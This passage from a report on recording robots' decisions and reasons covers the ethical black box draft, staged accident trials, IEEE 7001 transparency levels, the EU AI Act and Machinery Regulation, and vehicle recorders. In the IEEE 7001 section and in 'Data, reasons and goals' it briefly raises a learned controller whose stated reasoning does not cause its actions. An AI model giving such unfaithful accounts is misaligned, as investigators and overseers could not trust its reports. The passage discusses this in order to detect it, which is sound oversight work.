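The field for a decision and its reason is optional, as are those for sensors and motors. The draft makes only the robot's clock time and the checksum compulsory in these entries. There is no field for goals or intentions, though a manufacturer could record them in one of the fields it is free to define. A separate record must give the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so the patient would at least know whom to ask.

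Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could also help a robot answer "why did you just do that?" But they note that the robot's controller would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule. A separate program that could read the record but not command the robot would avoid this problem.

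### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project tested the recorder in mock investigations. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident involving a Pepper care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the robot's logs and correctly worked out its part in the accident. In June 2023, other investigators found out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved. The scenario included a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour.

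*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another test in more detail. A warehouse worker, Paul, is wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms when he gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike. Mike falls and says that Paul pushed him on purpose. Paul goes back to work unsupervised, and a box drops on his face. The recorder stored 12 values every second, including elbow positions and the signals that activated the elbow motors.

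When the box fell, every value went to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, as scripted. They were much less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike during the scuffle. The record showed that the exoskeleton's arms did not move at the time, so he might not have, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data from being recorded.

The investigators found the data hard to understand and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. At the debriefing, they also asked for a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was on and working, because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed. So although the finding about the power loss was correct, the record alone couldn't establish it.

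These trials suggest that investigators can use a recorder to reconstruct events. They don't measure how much a recorder helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. They also reveal little about recording a robot's reasons for acting, since the exoskeleton's "decisions" were only signals to its elbow motors. The missing data might have shown that Paul moved his arm, but not whether he meant to push Mike.

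### IEEE 7001

Under IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, disclosures should include reasons for a system's actions. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published the standard in March 2022 and lists it as active. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Its drafters wanted to make transparency something an assessor could test. They set levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give a shortened version of two sets of levels for robots, taken from the draft:

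| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
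| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

Louise Dennis was one of the drafters. The drafters' paper cites Koeman and colleagues' button as a way to provide the "why" function. A robot can have this function without meeting the lower levels for users, but each level for investigators builds on the one below it.

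The drafters recommend choosing the levels by assessing the ethical risks. In one of their examples, a company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The case for level 4 is stronger for the delivery robot, which must choose between routes that affect patients differently.

A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual but no recorder would comply. The drafters say it is misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and they want manufacturers to state the level reached for every group.

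They also define transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision. This definition should rule out a learned controller whose written reasoning has no effect on its movements. Checking that the robot has a "why" function would not detect such a controller, so an assessor would also have to alter the reasoning and see whether the movement changed.

### The EU AI Act

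The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but the duties most relevant here apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers what the system can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system.

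Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Since July 2026, few of these duties apply directly to ordinary robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved machinery to a different section of its list of regulated products. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this means the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery law.

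The Act can still apply to robots that are medical devices or toys, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for AI in such products apply from 2 August 2028. The duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or education, apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation covers only this second category. April, the rejected job applicant in Baum and colleagues' example, could have that right, but a patient woken by a delivery robot would not.

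The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". The AI must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely for automation or service efficiency don't count. In a surgical robot, software that keeps the instruments away from an artery might qualify, but scheduling software would not.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change for machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

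### The Machinery Regulation

Machinery law has its own recording duty. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), applies from 20 January 2027 and will probably cover the hospital robot, since carrying medicine doesn't make a robot a medical device. Annex III requires certain machines to allow the recording of data on the "safety-related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year.

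This may be enough for the forklift, but it has three limits that matter for the detour. First, it applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", which probably excludes an agent program whose plans never change. It is less clear whether it includes a network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it. Second, the duty covers safety systems, so it might apply to the software that stops the robot from hitting people but not to the program that chose the noisy corridor. Third, the data serves only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements, and the clause gives neither the patient nor the hospital a right to see the data.

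A separate clause requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software that must stay available for five years after each upload. The log could help an investigator find out whether a software update changed the robot's behaviour.

The same annex's rules on ergonomics come closest to addressing intention. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, such as "what it is going to do and why". For example, a robot might announce "main corridor blocked, going round by the wards". However, the clause doesn't require the robot to store these announcements.

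### Automated vehicles

Rules for road vehicles are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can stay in lane without the driver steering. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Some entries include a reason from a short list, such as a system failure or the driver braking. An investigator can use these entries to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which may protect a driver from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But the car doesn't have to record how it classified an obstacle or why it swerved instead of braking.

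Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further for driverless vehicles. Their keepers must store data such as position, speed, weather conditions and commands sent from outside, including when there is a near miss or a remote supervisor intervenes. For a hospital robot, the equivalent would be a record of every route a dispatcher approved. The long German list covers events and conditions but not the vehicle's reasons.

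### Data, reasons and goals

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does it require reasons? | Does it require a record of goals or intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box | Draft for comment | Optional | No |
| IEEE 7001, level 4 for investigators | Active, voluntary | Yes | No |
| AI Act, logging | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 | No | No |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Tied to high-risk uses, whose duties start in December 2027 | Yes, for some decisions about people | No |
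| Machinery Regulation, recording | Applies from January 2027 | Perhaps, as part of the decision-making process | No |
| Machinery Regulation, informing operators | Applies from January 2027 | Yes | No, although the machine must communicate its plans |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Only from a fixed list | No |

None of these rules requires an explicit record of the robot's goals. An agent program could meet level 4 of IEEE 7001 by exporting its trace, including its goals. The entry "took back corridor, main one blocked" also gives a reason, but an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the robot expected to wake anyone.

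General rules arguably should not require robots to record goals. Many learned controllers have no written goals, and a manufacturer forced to supply some might attach a plausible list that had nothing to do with the robot's choices. A better rule would require manufacturers to show that any reasons they record influenced the decision. Where a controller has explicit goals and beliefs, the rule could also require it to record the ones it used. This would take little extra work and would help investigators distinguish the robot's aims from side effects.

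### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones the problem. According to the amendment, the burden is heavier than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Recording decisions need not add much to that burden, since Koeman and colleagues' game-playing agents slowed down only slightly when they stored just the changes. Testing and certification probably add far more, and for a learned controller, finding faithful reasons to record may be the largest part of the burden.

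Recording too little also has drawbacks. Love and colleagues recommend continuously logging key events in sensing, movement and decision-making, because general logs can help explain problems that nobody anticipated.

Privacy is a harder objection in a hospital, where the robot's cameras and microphones pick up patients and visitors. A log of beliefs and decisions would reveal less than video, but without images an investigator might never learn that the "obstacle" was a reflection. The hospital could delete images quickly unless someone reports an incident. Germany has a similar rule for automated cars that still have a driver. Data on who was in control must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

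Manufacturers may also fear that detailed records will expose trade secrets or help attackers. IEEE 7001's drafters accept that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security. One reply is to give different people different amounts of information, so that an investigator sees the full log in confidence and the nurse hears a short explanation. The Machinery Regulation goes further in protecting manufacturers, because its recording clause gives access only to authorities. Under German law, by contrast, a car's keeper must have the data passed to people who need it for a legal claim arising from an accident.

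Courts may also soon be able to order a robot's manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to an injured patient, with protection for trade secrets. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives them this power, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
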